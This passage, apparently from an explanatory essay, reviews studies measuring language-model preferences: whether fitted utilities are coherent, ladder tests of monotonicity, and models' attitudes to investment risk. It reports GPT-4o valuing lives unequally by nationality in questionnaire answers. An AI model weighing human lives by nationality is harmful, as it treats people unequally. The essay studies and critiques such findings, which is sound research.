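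Mazeika replied that people everywhere get terminal illnesses, so the malaria example doesn't apply to the original question. He said the fitted values stayed stable when the researchers rephrased their comparisons and during long programming tasks. But he agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function for all circumstances. Asking a model to adopt a different persona changed its values, and letting it reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one to one.

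Other readers doubted that the answers show what GPT-4o would do if lives were at stake, because a questionnaire doesn't resemble a real emergency. This objection seems right about the headline ratio. We can conclude that GPT-4o valued lives unequally in its answers, but not that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

### Making one option gradually better

A model can give consistent answers about a fixed list of outcomes and still respond oddly when one of the outcomes changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested for this in *Incoherent Values* (June 2026). They took statements from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, changing one feature at a time. For instance, a statement about a recession could range from very deep to mild. After checking the results, they kept 100 ladders.

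They then compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement over a fixed one as the ladder's statement improved. A curve passed if it never fell. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for some of the models, with and without time to reason before answering.

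| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, so size did not reliably predict the score. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that the earlier study had overstated how coherent models are, and found no sign that coherence simply increases with capability.

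A consistent model that preferred deep recessions would fail this test, because its curves would fall as the recessions became milder. The researchers therefore also asked each model to compare the steps of a ladder directly. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 preferred the supposedly better step 99.4% of the time, so its falling curves conflicted with its direct answers.

Under this pass mark, a small drop can fail a curve, but a flat curve passes. If a model chooses a statement 95% of the time and an improved version 90% of the time, its curve fails, even though the model prefers the statement to its rival both times and has no cycle. This helps explain how models could produce so few cycles in the earlier study and so many falling curves here. A model that always rejects the ladder's statement passes because its curve is flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, and with reasoning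 on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend. Some of its passes may therefore come from answers that hardly changed as the statement improved.

### Coherent models that disagree

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) tested 12 models on investments. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios, and the model had to choose one without reasoning first. Every model's preferences were transitive in at least 86% of the sets of three portfolios that tested transitivity, and four models never violated it.

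The models handled irrelevant details less well. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the labels. This is harmless in itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster found that such changes mostly affected the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

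To measure attitudes to risk, they fitted this utility function to each model's choices, where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, but β ranged from about 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. The fitted utilities are:

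| Model | Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 4.6 | 7.8 | Riskier |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.0 | −3.6 | Safer |

Both models scored above 95% on transitivity, but their fitted preferences rank these portfolios in opposite orders. An investor who checked only for money pumps would have no reason to prefer one model's advice to the other's, even though the difference could matter a great deal to someone about to retire.

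The researchers then trained another model, Llama 3.1 (8B), toward two different attitudes to risk, one close to indifference and one more cautious. The trained model's choices closely matched both targets. Mazeika and colleagues had also changed a model's values by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including on questions that weren't part of the training. In both studies, people chose which preferences to train into the model and could have chosen others.

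We therefore need one measurement of whether a model's preferences are coherent and another of what they are. For example, three machines could all prefer to save more lives but weigh those lives differently. The first values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, the second does the reverse, and the third values them equally. All three can have complete and transitive preferences, and all would pass a ladder test in which the number of lives saved goes up step by step. Someone who objects to the first machine needs a premise about the equal value of lives, just as Harsanyi's group needed a premise about how much Ann and Bob should count.

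Ajayi and colleagues similarly distinguish reasonable values from coherent ones, and argue that we can trust an autonomous system only if its values are both. They suggest using their test as a training signal to make models more coherent. That could make a model easier to predict, but if the model started with the first machine's values, the training could also make it favour Japanese lives more consistently.
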